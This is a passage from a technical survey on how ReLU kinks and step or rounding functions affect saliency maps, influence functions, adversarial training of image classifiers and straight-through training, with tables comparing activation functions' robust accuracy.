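where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the target, $g$ the network's output and $x'$ the perturbed image. The second term keeps the output almost unchanged.

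They also used softplus to compute the steps, usually raising β from 10 to 100 during the attack. At low β, many units have a non-negligible second derivative, and as β rises the network becomes close to the original. For DenseNet-121 they raised β from 30 to 300, because at smaller values the softplus maps did not resemble the ReLU maps. They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, with 100 images per method. On the original ReLU network, the perturbed images kept their labels and had maps close to their targets, and the median change in output was around 0.001. Comparable attacks worked on three other networks. Because they used the smoothed network only to find these images, the attack's success does not depend on how well softplus approximates ReLU.

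Dombrowski and colleagues also use smoothing as a defence. They prove that when an input moves along a surface of constant output, the direction of a softplus network's gradient changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance, where $C$ depends on the weights. This bound grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU. They therefore leave the classifier unchanged but compute its map with softplus, and find that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. In their tests, this recovered the original map from manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted them directly.

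For a single unit, the slope of softplus at $z$ is the probability that $z$ plus logistic noise with scale $1/\beta$ is positive, which is the average slope of ReLU over noisy copies of the pre-activation. SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the gradient over 10 to 50 noisy copies of an image, while smoothing the activation needs only one pass. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the connection between SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing for one layer and report that the maps look similar for deeper networks.

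The smoothed map is more stable because it gives the gradient of a smoother version of the network rather than the original. At β = 1 each unit's output can differ from ReLU's by up to 0.69, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that at small β the gradient maps start to resemble those of other explanation methods.

### Influence functions

Influence functions use the Hessian with respect to the weights. They estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had counted more or less, without retraining the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied this classical statistical tool to modern machine learning.

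Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average training loss, and add a small extra weight ε to an example $z$. At the new minimum, the gradient of the average loss plus $\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the average loss in the weights. Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to ε = −1/n. The derivation assumes that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex.

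For a ReLU network this Hessian is usually not zero, because later weights multiply earlier ones. But it does not account for the kinks, and training can settle exactly on one. For example, the objective $w^2/4 + \max(0,\,1-w)$ has its minimum at the kink $w = 1$. Adding $0.1w$ does not move the minimum, because the slope still changes from negative to positive there. The Hessian away from the kink is 1/2, so the formula wrongly predicts a shift of −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. If we replace the maximum with softplus at β = 1000, the second derivative at the minimum is about 250 and the predicted shift is −0.0004, close to the true shift of zero.

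Koh and Liang ran this test on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is the score for the correct label. Influence functions computed directly from this loss were inaccurate. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but replaced the loss in the calculation with $t\ln(1+e^{(1-s)/t})$, which is softplus with β = 1/t. With $t = 0.001$, the predicted effects of removing training examples closely matched the effects of removing them and retraining with the original loss. The test covered only a linear model with a convex training problem.

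*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) cites four papers that found influence functions inaccurate for modern deep networks, and a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), agrees that the original form performs poorly. Kinks are not the main explanation for this inaccuracy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that large networks have many equally good minima and that training usually stops before reaching one. The Hessian can then have zero or negative eigenvalues, and the formula breaks down even for a smooth network.

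Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the versions used in practice answer a different question from the effect of retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) gives a compact form of the objective. For one example $z$ and trained weights $\theta_0$, it is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

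Here $D$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's outputs have moved from their old values. For the loss $\tfrac12(u-y)^2$, it is half the squared change in the output $u$. Minimizing the objective therefore shows how the weights would change if we altered the importance of $z$ while discouraging changes to the other predictions and to the weights. At ε = 0 the solution is $\theta_0$, even if training never reached a minimum.

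To first order in ε, the weights change by $-\epsilon(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the average of $J^{\top}AJ$ over the training examples, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights and $A$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For common losses, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G + \lambda I$ is invertible.

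This also removes the need for a softplus copy of the network, because the matrix $G$ contains only the network's first derivatives. Kinks can still cause errors when the weights change enough to switch units on or off. The result no longer estimates what retraining would do.

Influence estimates can be as fragile as saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues trained only the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers, then perturbed 200 test images to change which training pictures appeared most influential. After changes of 8 per pixel, an average of only two of the five most influential pictures stayed in the top five. Random changes of about 10 lowered the rank correlation of the influences only to 0.8. The attack did not need to replace ReLU with softplus, because it uses a mixed second derivative, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect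 to the input. For ReLU, this derivative is not zero everywhere. It equals 1 where $\max(0, wx)$ is active.

### Alternatives for many solutions and for kinks

If a network has many equally good solutions, we can ask how the whole set moves when the training data change. *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2024) illustrates this with the model $w_1w_2x$, trained on inputs 1 and 2 with targets 2 and 4. Every pair of weights with $w_1w_2 = 2$ fits perfectly, so the Hessian has no inverse and the usual influence formula does not apply.

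Suppose training found the weights (1, 2), and the inputs then shrink to 0.8 and 1.6. We can still solve for the weight changes $v_1$ and $v_2$ without inverting the Hessian. Any $v_1$ and $v_2$ that satisfy $2v_1 + v_2 = 0.4$ restore the fit to first order. The shortest such change gives the weights (1.16, 2.08) and reduces the loss from 0.4 to about 0.012. The exact new solutions satisfy $w_1w_2 = 2.5$.

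Wang and colleagues also state that, for small changes in the data, the solution set of a fully connected ReLU network moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change. Their proof treats each unit as permanently on or off, so it handles multiple solutions but not kinks. It also assumes zero training error and that a certain matrix of second derivatives has full rank. For a network with one output and zero training error, the rank of this matrix cannot exceed the number of training examples, so the two assumptions conflict whenever there are more weights than training examples. They also conflict in the example above.

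The method was still useful for small changes on ResNet56, an image classifier. After a perturbation of ten training images, the estimated weights reduced the loss on those images from 0.0045 to 0.00006. With a perturbation ten times as large, or 2 percent of the data's norm, they reduced it only from 3.35 to 1.9. The estimated change in the weights was also about 3.5 times as large as the change from retraining. The method can find weights that fit the new data, but they may not be the weights that training would reach.

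In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) replace ReLU with softplus and define the ReLU network's influence function as the limit of the smooth network's influence function as the softplus becomes infinitely sharp. The limit exists even though softplus's largest second derivative grows without bound. If the model is correct, the prediction errors average to zero, which removes the network's second derivatives from the formula. Only first derivatives remain, as in the Gauss–Newton matrix, and at a kink any member of the Clarke subdifferential can replace them.

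The paper uses the result to show that ordinary least-squares training of a ReLU network has unbounded influence, so one extreme target value can shift the fit by an unlimited amount. The paper's own training method keeps the influence bounded. The theory covers single-output regression and describes the population the data come from, not a particular trained network.

When the minimum lies at a kink, the limit of influence functions from smoothed models need not describe the original model. The objective $w^2/2 + \max(0,w)$ has its minimum at zero. Adding $\epsilon w$ for a small positive $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to $-\epsilon$, but subtracting $\epsilon w$ leaves it at zero, so the response depends on the direction of the change. If softplus replaces $\max(0,w)$, the influence function gives the same rate of change in both directions. That rate shrinks to zero as $\beta$ grows, which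 is correct only when $\epsilon w$ is subtracted.

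## Experiments that replace ReLU with smooth activations

Researchers also replace ReLU with smooth activations to train networks that resist attacks. They suspect the jump in ReLU's slope at zero interferes with adversarial training, a defence that uses gradients twice in every training step. Experiments support this in some settings, but the benefit varies widely, and smooth activations sometimes do worse than ReLU.

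### The two steps of adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. For each batch of training images, it first looks for perturbations δ that raise the loss as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

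The search for δ usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). PGD usually starts from a random point and limits the total change to each pixel to ε. Each extra step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training methods designed to save computation use only one step.

A kink could interfere with either half of this process. Suppose a ReLU unit has a pre-activation of −0.01. Its slope is 0, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient that a tiny push would switch the unit on. The attacker may then choose a weaker perturbation, and the network trains on examples that are too easy. The zero slope also prevents this image from contributing to the update of the unit's incoming weights. Softplus with sharpness 10 has slope 0.475 at −0.01, so the unit contributes to the gradients used in both steps.

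### Smoothing only the gradients

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) was the first large test of this idea. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs altered by one-step attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels out of 255. They then measured robust accuracy, the share of test images the network still classified correctly under attack, using a 200-step attack with the same pixel limit.

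In the first experiments, the network always used ReLU to compute its output. Softplus's slope replaced ReLU's only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The finished network was therefore an ordinary ReLU network, so any gain had to come from better training.

| Where softplus's slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding the perturbation | 68.3% | 34.5% |
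| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

More computation did not have the same effect. Adding a second attack step during training raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and doubling the length of training lowered it by 1.8 points.

Xie and colleagues also used softplus's slope to compute the gradient for single-step attacks on trained ReLU networks. A normally trained network had 12.9 percent accuracy under this attack, compared with 16.9 percent when the attack used the usual gradient. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 48.0 and 48.7 percent. The usual gradient was correct for both networks, but the deliberately inaccurate one gave a stronger attack. Softplus's slope is an average of ReLU's slope over nearby pre-activations, so it contains some information about kinks that the perturbation might cross.

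Using softplus in the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7 percent. SiLU did best, with 42.3 percent robust and 69.7 percent clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues got a smaller improvement, to 39.4 percent robust accuracy, by keeping ReLU and making the network three times as deep.

### Smaller gains in later work

On CIFAR-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU raised robust accuracy by only 0.8 points, or 1.13 points with extra unlabelled images. Averaging the weights during training gave a larger gain of 1.41 points without the extra images. The ranking of the other activations changed with the extra images. The paper concludes that ReLU remains a good choice.

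The best activation can also depend on the training recipe. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared ReLU with SiLU, softplus and GELU, using the best setting for each of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. With 100 passes over the data, ReLU did best in most comparisons on three datasets. With 400 passes, larger batches and weight averaging, SiLU did better on CIFAR-10. The smooth activations also needed batch normalisation's scale and shift parameters to be excluded from weight decay.

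A likely reason is that the scale parameter sets the typical size of the pre-activations. Shrinking them by a positive factor $c$ only rescales ReLU's output, because $\max(0,cz) = c\max(0,z)$. But SiLU is close to the straight line $z/2$ for small $z$, so weight decay can make a SiLU network almost linear.

The comparison between smooth activations and ReLU also depends on when training stops. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that SiLU greatly reduces this overfitting. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, their SiLU network had 24.29 percent robust accuracy at the end of training, and their ReLU network had 18.81 percent. But at the checkpoints that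 did best on validation images, the two were almost equal, with 25.82 percent for SiLU and 25.91 percent for ReLU.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 and a wider 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without six million synthetic images. Adding the images reversed the ranking of the activation functions. The table compares fixed SiLU with ReLU in four of these works.

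| Work | Training data and network | SiLU's robust accuracy minus ReLU's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +9.3 |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* | CIFAR-10 | +0.8 |
| same | CIFAR-10 and unlabelled images | +1.1 |
| Singla and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, best checkpoint | −1.7 |
| same | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, best checkpoint | −0.1 |
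| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +2.2 |
| same | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | +1.5 |
| same | CIFAR-10 and synthetic images, ResNet-18 | +0.4 |
| same | CIFAR-10 and synthetic images, wide ResNet | −4.2 |

The ImageNet gain is far larger than the others. One possible reason is that Xie and colleagues trained with one-step attacks, whereas Singla and colleagues and Dai and colleagues used ten steps. A ten-step attack can correct an early mistake, so smoothing helps less. But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because in Xie and colleagues' one-step test on CIFAR-10, softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points while SiLU and ELU lowered it. The SiLU network had trouble fitting even the training images, with a training error 4.1 points higher than the ReLU network's.

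One-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but remains defenceless against stronger ones. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) cites work in which both SiLU and leaky ReLU reduced this problem. Leaky ReLU has a kink, so the benefit does not depend on a continuous derivative.

### Separating smoothness from other differences

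SiLU differs from ReLU in more than smoothness. It gives negative outputs for negative inputs, has a non-zero slope for most of them, and returns 0.73 rather than 1 for an input of 1. Any of these differences could affect training. The backward-only experiments don't isolate smoothness either, because softplus's non-zero slope for negative inputs lets the weights of inactive units update, as leaky ReLU's would.

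Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU to test whether the response to negative inputs explains the gain. It is zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, and for positive inputs it is

$$x - \frac{\ln(1+\alpha x)}{\alpha}.$$

Its slope is $\alpha x/(1+\alpha x)$, which rises continuously from zero. On ImageNet it reached 40.3 percent robust accuracy, 7.3 points more than ReLU, so most of the gain does not require responding to negative inputs. However, each layer learned its own α, which gave the network flexibility that ReLU lacks.

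A comparison of ELU with CELU, its continuously differentiable version, avoids that problem because α is fixed. When α = 1, the two functions are identical, and robust accuracy on ImageNet was 41.1 percent. For any other α, only ELU has a kink.

| α | Size of ELU's slope jump | Change in ELU's robust accuracy (points) | Change in CELU's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
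| 1.6 | 0.6 | −3.7 | −0.3 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | −6.2 | −0.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −7.9 | −0.5 |

At α = 2, ELU's slope jumps at zero by as much as ReLU's, and ELU was almost exactly as robust as ReLU. This is good evidence that the kink itself was harmful in one-step training on ImageNet. The control is imperfect because ELU at this setting is also twice as steep as CELU just below zero.

Kinks mattered much less when Singla and colleagues trained networks against ten-step attacks. They varied leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs from −0.2 to 0.5, which reduced the jump in slope at zero from 1.2 to 0.5. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images stayed between 48.2 and 49.6 percent. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack fell from 37.7 to 4.0 points, mainly because the network fitted the training images less closely. SiLU, which is smooth, reduces overfitting in the same way, but this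 effect doesn't require smoothness either, since leaky ReLU has it despite its kink.

Dai and colleagues controlled for flexibility by giving both kinked and smooth activations learnable parameters. In the table, PReLU has a learnable slope for negative inputs, and PReLU⁺ has one for positive inputs. ReBLU is zero for negative inputs and curves by a learnable amount for positive ones, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. PSoftplus and PSiLU have a learnable parameter that sets how sharply they bend, and PSSiLU has a second that controls its response to negative inputs. Each parameter has a single value across the whole network. The figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

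| Activation | Kink | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with synthetic images | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| PReLU | yes | 43.53% | 53.66% | 43.62% | 58.74% |
| PReLU⁺ | yes | 42.34% | 54.21% | 45.05% | 59.13% |
| ReBLU | yes | 44.91% | 53.74% | 46.93% | 59.62% |
| PSoftplus | no | 44.48% | 56.78% | 46.68% | 60.94% |
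| PSiLU | no | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| PSSiLU | no | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

With the synthetic images, every smooth activation beat every kinked one on both networks. Kinked activations with a learnable parameter stayed within a point of ReLU, so the parameter was not enough on its own. Without the synthetic images, the two groups' results overlapped.

Differences in training can also change robustness by as much as the gains in this table. Dai and colleagues penalised PSSiLU's second parameter to prevent overfitting, and it ended at zero, which makes PSSiLU the same function as PSiLU. Yet with the synthetic images, PSSiLU was 3.0 points more robust than PSiLU on ResNet-18 and 1.6 points more on the wide ResNet. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra parameter helped training find a better solution.

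### How sharply an activation should bend

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) ask how smooth an activation should be. They define an activation's curvature as the largest absolute value of its second derivative, and use it to measure how sharply the activation bends.

The experiments use three families of activations. The first is softplus with sharpness α. Differentiating it and multiplying by $x$ gives the second, $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, which is SiLU when α = 1. Repeating the operation gives the third. Their curvatures are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively, so a curvature of 7 requires α = 28, 14 or 7. This allows comparisons of different formulas at the same curvature, or the same formula at different curvatures.

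Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each family and each whole-number α from 1 to 50. They attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack, allowing every pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The three families had different robust accuracies at the same α, but almost equal accuracies at the same curvature, up to a curvature of about 15. Robustness was highest for curvatures between 4 and 10. Tests with a wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 and two other adversarial training methods gave the same range. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring values may be noise.

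| Activation | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | kink | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Leaky ReLU | kink | 84.52% | 51.24% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| First family, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Second family, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third family, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

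(Mish is a smooth activation similar to SiLU. Yu and colleagues give its curvature as 0.362, but its second derivative at zero is 0.64.)

SiLU, Mish and ELU were all less robust than ReLU, so smoothness alone did not help here. Curvature does not fully explain the results either, because ELU has a higher curvature than GELU but was 8.6 points less robust. The best activations were those most similar to ReLU. Softplus with α = 28 never differs from ReLU by more than 0.025, and nearly all of its change in slope happens within 0.1 of zero.

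The three families are therefore very similar at a curvature of 7, and for negative inputs their outputs all stay within about 0.04 of zero. Their agreement shows that the exact formula matters little near ReLU, but it doesn't rule out an effect of larger negative outputs, such as ELU's, which approach −1.

An earlier experiment by Singla and colleagues supports the finding that a fairly sharp bend works well. They tested the second family at curvatures from 0.25 to 5, and robust accuracy at the end of training rose steadily with curvature, from 45.24 to 50.63 percent. At its best checkpoint, the sharpest version beat ReLU by only 0.33 points.

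### Curvature depends on scale

Changing α does not change which functions a network can represent. Take a unit from the second family with pre-activation $z$ and outgoing weight $a$. Its contribution to the next layer is

$$a\,\frac{z}{1+e^{-\alpha z}} = \frac{a}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha z).$$

An ordinary SiLU unit can therefore compute the same function if we multiply its incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α. This rescaling also works through a whole ResNet, except for the effect of the tiny constant in batch normalisation.

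The second family with α = 14 was 6.7 points more robust than SiLU, but the two networks can compute the same functions, so the difference must come from training. The starting weights, the size of the training steps and weight decay all have different effects when the same function has differently scaled weights. The best range of 4 to 10 is therefore likely to depend on the typical size of the pre-activations, and may not carry over to networks without batch normalisation.

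Yu and colleagues explain the best range by how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. They use the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ and a network with one hidden layer. For a unit with outgoing weight $a$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on input $x_j$ is

$$\big(a\,\sigma'(z)\,x_j\big)^2 + (f-y)\,a\,\sigma''(z)\,x_j^2.$$

A large second derivative σ″ can make the last term large. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, the overall size of these second derivatives was smallest for curvatures between 4 and 10. The networks were trained normally, however, so the link to adversarial training is indirect. The formula also doesn't explain ReLU's result. They treat ReLU's curvature as infinite, but its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the last term disappears.

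### Kinks that smooth activations cannot remove

An analysis of sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but may change them a lot, handles jumps more directly. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, study how much the gradient of the adversarial loss can change between two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂. They first assume a smooth network, whose gradients change at most in proportion to changes in the weights and the input. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for the two settings, then

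$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + B, \qquad B = L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta.$$

$L_\theta$ limits how fast the class scores change with the weights, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast their gradients change with the input. The term $B$ does not shrink to zero as the two settings approach each other, so the bound allows the gradient to jump. An upper bound does not prove that jumps occur, but a simple example shows that they can. Let the loss be $w\delta$, which is smooth in both variables, and let the attacker choose any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The worst loss is $|w|$, which has a kink at $w = 0$, where the attacker's best choice switches from −1 to 1.

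Adversarial training can therefore have a non-smooth objective even when every activation is smooth. The assumption about gradients fails for ReLU networks, so Zhong and colleagues extend their analysis by adding a constant to the assumption for the largest jump in the network's gradient, which makes $B$ larger. On this account, a kink in the activation adds limited harm to that caused by the attacker's jumps. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues better than infinite curvature does, since ReLU was only 3.4 points less robust than their best activation and more robust than several smooth ones.

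Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss instead of the activation. They replace hard labels with softer probabilities and use a loss that balances performance on clean and attacked images.

### Why the strength of the test attack matters

The clearest result in favour of ReLU comes from a weak test. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eleven activations, using PGD attacks and noisy images. They compared three kinds of training attack and two learning-rate schedules. Most of the alternatives beat ReLU on either clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both, and they conclude that ReLU is the best overall choice. (They count SELU among their seven smooth activations, although it has a kink.)

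Dang and colleagues compared the activations using FGSM. They also added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the largest change the attack could make to a pixel. Such noise can disrupt a perturbation designed without it, as in Rynkiewicz's test with the hog photograph. The training recipe also had a large effect. In one comparison, robust accuracy fell from 65.41 to 55.95 percent when only the learning-rate schedule changed.

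FGSM can also make ReLU networks look more robust than they are. Xie and colleagues found that one-step attacks on ReLU networks worked better when they used softplus slopes in place of ReLU's. But the difference was only 0.7 points for their adversarially trained network, so this bias may be small in the networks that Dang and colleagues compared.

Weak attacks can make smooth networks look more robust than they are, too. Xie and colleagues' SiLU network had 48.7 percent accuracy under a 5-step attack, 43.7 percent under 10 steps and 42.3 percent under 200. In the sparse setting, a network that Zhong and colleagues trained against one-step attacks classified 90.4 percent of images correctly under a one-step attack and none under a strong one. Gradient masking can also make a network look robust, so a fair comparison needs attacks that do not rely entirely on gradients, such as the one included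 in AutoAttack.

A property that helps against weak attacks may not help against strong ones. Dai and colleagues first tested normally trained networks with weak attacks and found that activations with positive outputs for negative inputs were more robust. Adversarial training then led PReLU to produce such outputs, but it was no more robust than ReLU against the stronger AutoAttack.

Tests with strong attacks have not settled whether SiLU is better than ReLU. Under AutoAttack, SiLU ranged from 2.2 points better than ReLU to 4.2 points worse in Dai and colleagues' experiments, and was 3.3 points worse in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

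## Networks with steps, rounding and hard choices

A kink changes only a function's slope, but a jump changes its value, so even a tiny step across a jump can have a large effect. The sign function has one jump, and rounding has many smaller ones. Both functions are constant between jumps, so their derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

### A unit with rounding

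Let $q(x)$ be $x$ rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and let the sign of $f(x) = 3q(x) - 1.1$ decide the label. At $x = 0.34$, $q$ is 0.3 and $f$ is −0.2. The derivative of $f$ exists there and equals 0, and any correct program returns that value. The usual first-order estimate of the smallest successful attack divides the margin by the gradient, so here it is infinite. But just past 0.35, $q$ becomes 0.4 and $f$ becomes 0.1, so a perturbation of slightly more than 0.01 changes the label.

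Rounding a network's inputs or activations makes the gradient with respect to the input zero. Rounding only its weights leaves that gradient unaffected but makes the gradient with respect to the unrounded weights zero, so gradient descent cannot improve them.

Step activations barely limit what functions a network can approximate. *Analytical aspects of non-differentiable neural networks* (Leonardi and Spallanzani, 2020) proves that networks with step activations can approximate any Lipschitz function on a cube to any accuracy, even if all weights before the last layer are −1, 0 or 1. For a function of one input between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, 400 units are enough for an error of 0.01. However accurate the approximation, the network's gradient is zero at almost every input.

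Finding good rounded weights is harder. Leonardi and Spallanzani construct a set of points that a unit with two unrestricted weights can classify perfectly. With 100 such points, scaling a perfect solution so that its larger weight is 1 and then rounding gives the weights (0, 1), which misclassify 98 points, even though the weights (1, 0) misclassify only two.

### Surrogate slopes

The usual way to train such networks is to compute the output with the true step but use a different slope, called a surrogate, in the backward pass. The straight-through estimator treats the step as the identity function, which has slope 1. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), Bengio, Léonard and Courville credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton. They also tried multiplying the gradient by the slope of a sigmoid, but the simpler version worked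 better.

For the unit with rounding, the straight-through estimator gives $f$ a slope of 3. This slope exactly predicts the effect of a step of 0.1, which always raises $f$ by 0.3. Since $q(x)$ is never more than 0.05 from $x$, the prediction for any step is wrong by at most 0.3. An error of that size is small compared with the change of 3 that a step of 1 produces, but the error can be large relative to the effect of a short step. From 0.34 to 0.36, for example, the predicted rise is 0.06 and the actual rise is 0.3.

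Bengio, Léonard and Courville say the straight-through estimator is biased, and has the right sign for a single layer but not necessarily for deeper networks. Even for a single layer, the sign can be wrong if the loss both rises and falls between the unit's two output values. Suppose a unit outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is $(h-0.6)^2$ for output $h$. The loss is 0.36 at 0 and 0.16 at 1, so making a 1 more likely lowers the average loss. But the straight-through slope is −1.2 when the output is 0 and 0.8 when it is 1, so its average is 0.4, which has the wrong sign.

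Proofs that training with the estimator works cover only special cases. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) studies a two-layer binarised network with $n$ normally distributed inputs. It proves that the average of the weights over training converges to the best solution if the number of examples is proportional to $n^2$, and that a number proportional to $n^4$ is enough for the final weights to converge. When the labels are noisy, the weights repeatedly reach the best solution exactly and then leave it. In experiments, the guarantees failed for some other input distributions. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that another line of work, which covers more activations and surrogates, also assumes data with a special structure.

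### Smoothing with noise

Another remedy is to add random noise before the step and average the output. In the example, let the noise be uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. At $x = 0.34$, it pushes the input past 0.35 with probability 0.4, so the average of $q$ is

$$0.6\times0.3 + 0.4\times0.4 = 0.34.$$

The average equals $x$ at every input, so the averaged unit is $3x - 1.1$, with slope 3. This is exactly the straight-through slope, which is wrong for the original unit at every input where a derivative exists. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) generalizes this connection by interpreting a surrogate slope as an approximation to the true gradient of a noisy network.

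The noise has to be wide enough to carry the input across a jump. If it only ranges from −0.005 to 0.005, an input of 0.34 always rounds to 0.3 and the averaged slope is zero again.

Results for the averaged unit may not hold for the original. The averaged unit changes sign at about 0.367, so no perturbation smaller than 0.026 can change its label at 0.34. But a perturbation of just over 0.01 can change the original unit's label at that input.

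### Treating the network as a limit of smooth ones

Leonardi and Spallanzani study how closely smoothed networks approximate the original. They add noise to each layer's parameters, replace the layer by its average output, and then compose the averaged layers. Let $\Phi$ be the original network, $\bar\Phi$ the smoothed one, $C_j$ the Lipschitz constant of layer $j$ in its input and parameters together, and $V_i$ the average distance of layer $i$'s noisy parameters from their true values. Then, for every input $x$,

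$$\|\bar\Phi(x) - \Phi(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{j=i}^{L} C_j\Big)V_i.$$

The theorem requires Lipschitz layers, with inputs and parameters in closed and bounded sets. A more general version allows any continuous layers. Both versions cover ReLU networks but not networks with steps.

With three layers, each with $C_j = 2$ and $V_i = 0.01$, the bound is $(8+4+2)\times0.01 = 0.14$. Noise in the first layer contributes the most because all three layers can amplify it. Leonardi and Spallanzani therefore suggest using less noise in earlier layers. Setting $V_i$ to 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01 would limit the total error to 0.06, with equal contributions from each layer.

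The bound applies to outputs, not gradients, which can still differ greatly near a kink.

No such bound can shrink to zero for a network with a jump, because any continuous approximation of a jump of size 1 must be wrong by at least about 1/2 at some inputs. Leonardi and Spallanzani prove the weaker result that, for step activations, the smoothed network's output at each fixed input approaches the original's as the smoothing decreases. This requires a condition they call rate convergence. The smoothed steps must approach their flat parts faster than their vertical part, and the errors from each layer must shrink quickly enough for the next layer.

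They show how smoothing can fail with the network $H(-H(x))$, where $H$ is 1 for zero and positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. For any negative $x$, the inner step gives 0 and the outer step gives $H(0) = 1$. The smoothed network replaces $H$ with a function that equals λ up to −λ² and then rises in a straight line to 1 at zero. With λ = 0.01, the inner function gives 0.01 for any $x$ below −0.0001. The outer function then receives −0.01, which is still on its flat part, and returns 0.01 instead of 1. As λ shrinks, the output approaches 0, which is the wrong answer, for every negative input.

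Even when the condition holds, the theorem does not bound the error for a given amount of smoothing. The theorem alone is therefore not enough to transfer a robustness certificate from the smoothed network to the original.

### Gradient masking

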